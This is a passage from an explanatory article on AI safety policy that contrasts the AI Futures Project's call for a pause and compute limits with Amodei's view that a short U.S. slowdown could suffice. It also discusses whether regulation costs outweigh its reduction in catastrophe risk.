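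The AI Futures Project thinks the steps are far too small. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. For the fifth principle, he would prefer limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because he doubts that anyone can yet judge whether a very capable model is safe. Kokotajlo had told the Associated Press in September that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for real action. The AI Futures Project has received money from Tallinn's fund, so its criticism, like Encode's attack on the draft bill, does not fit well with the theory that safety groups protect Anthropic.

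A law could shield large companies from competition and still be too weak to prevent much harm. If rules cost every developer $50 million a year and reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9% (the figures are invented), they would hurt small companies more than large ones and leave almost all the danger in place. So one group of critics may be right about the costs and the other about the benefits, even though they want opposite changes.

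Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei believes good decisions can make the risk very small. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. If a few extra months of safety work would be enough, the United States could slow down that much on its own and stay ahead. Lifland thinks the work would take many years, longer than any American lead, so a slowdown long enough to help would need an agreement with China.
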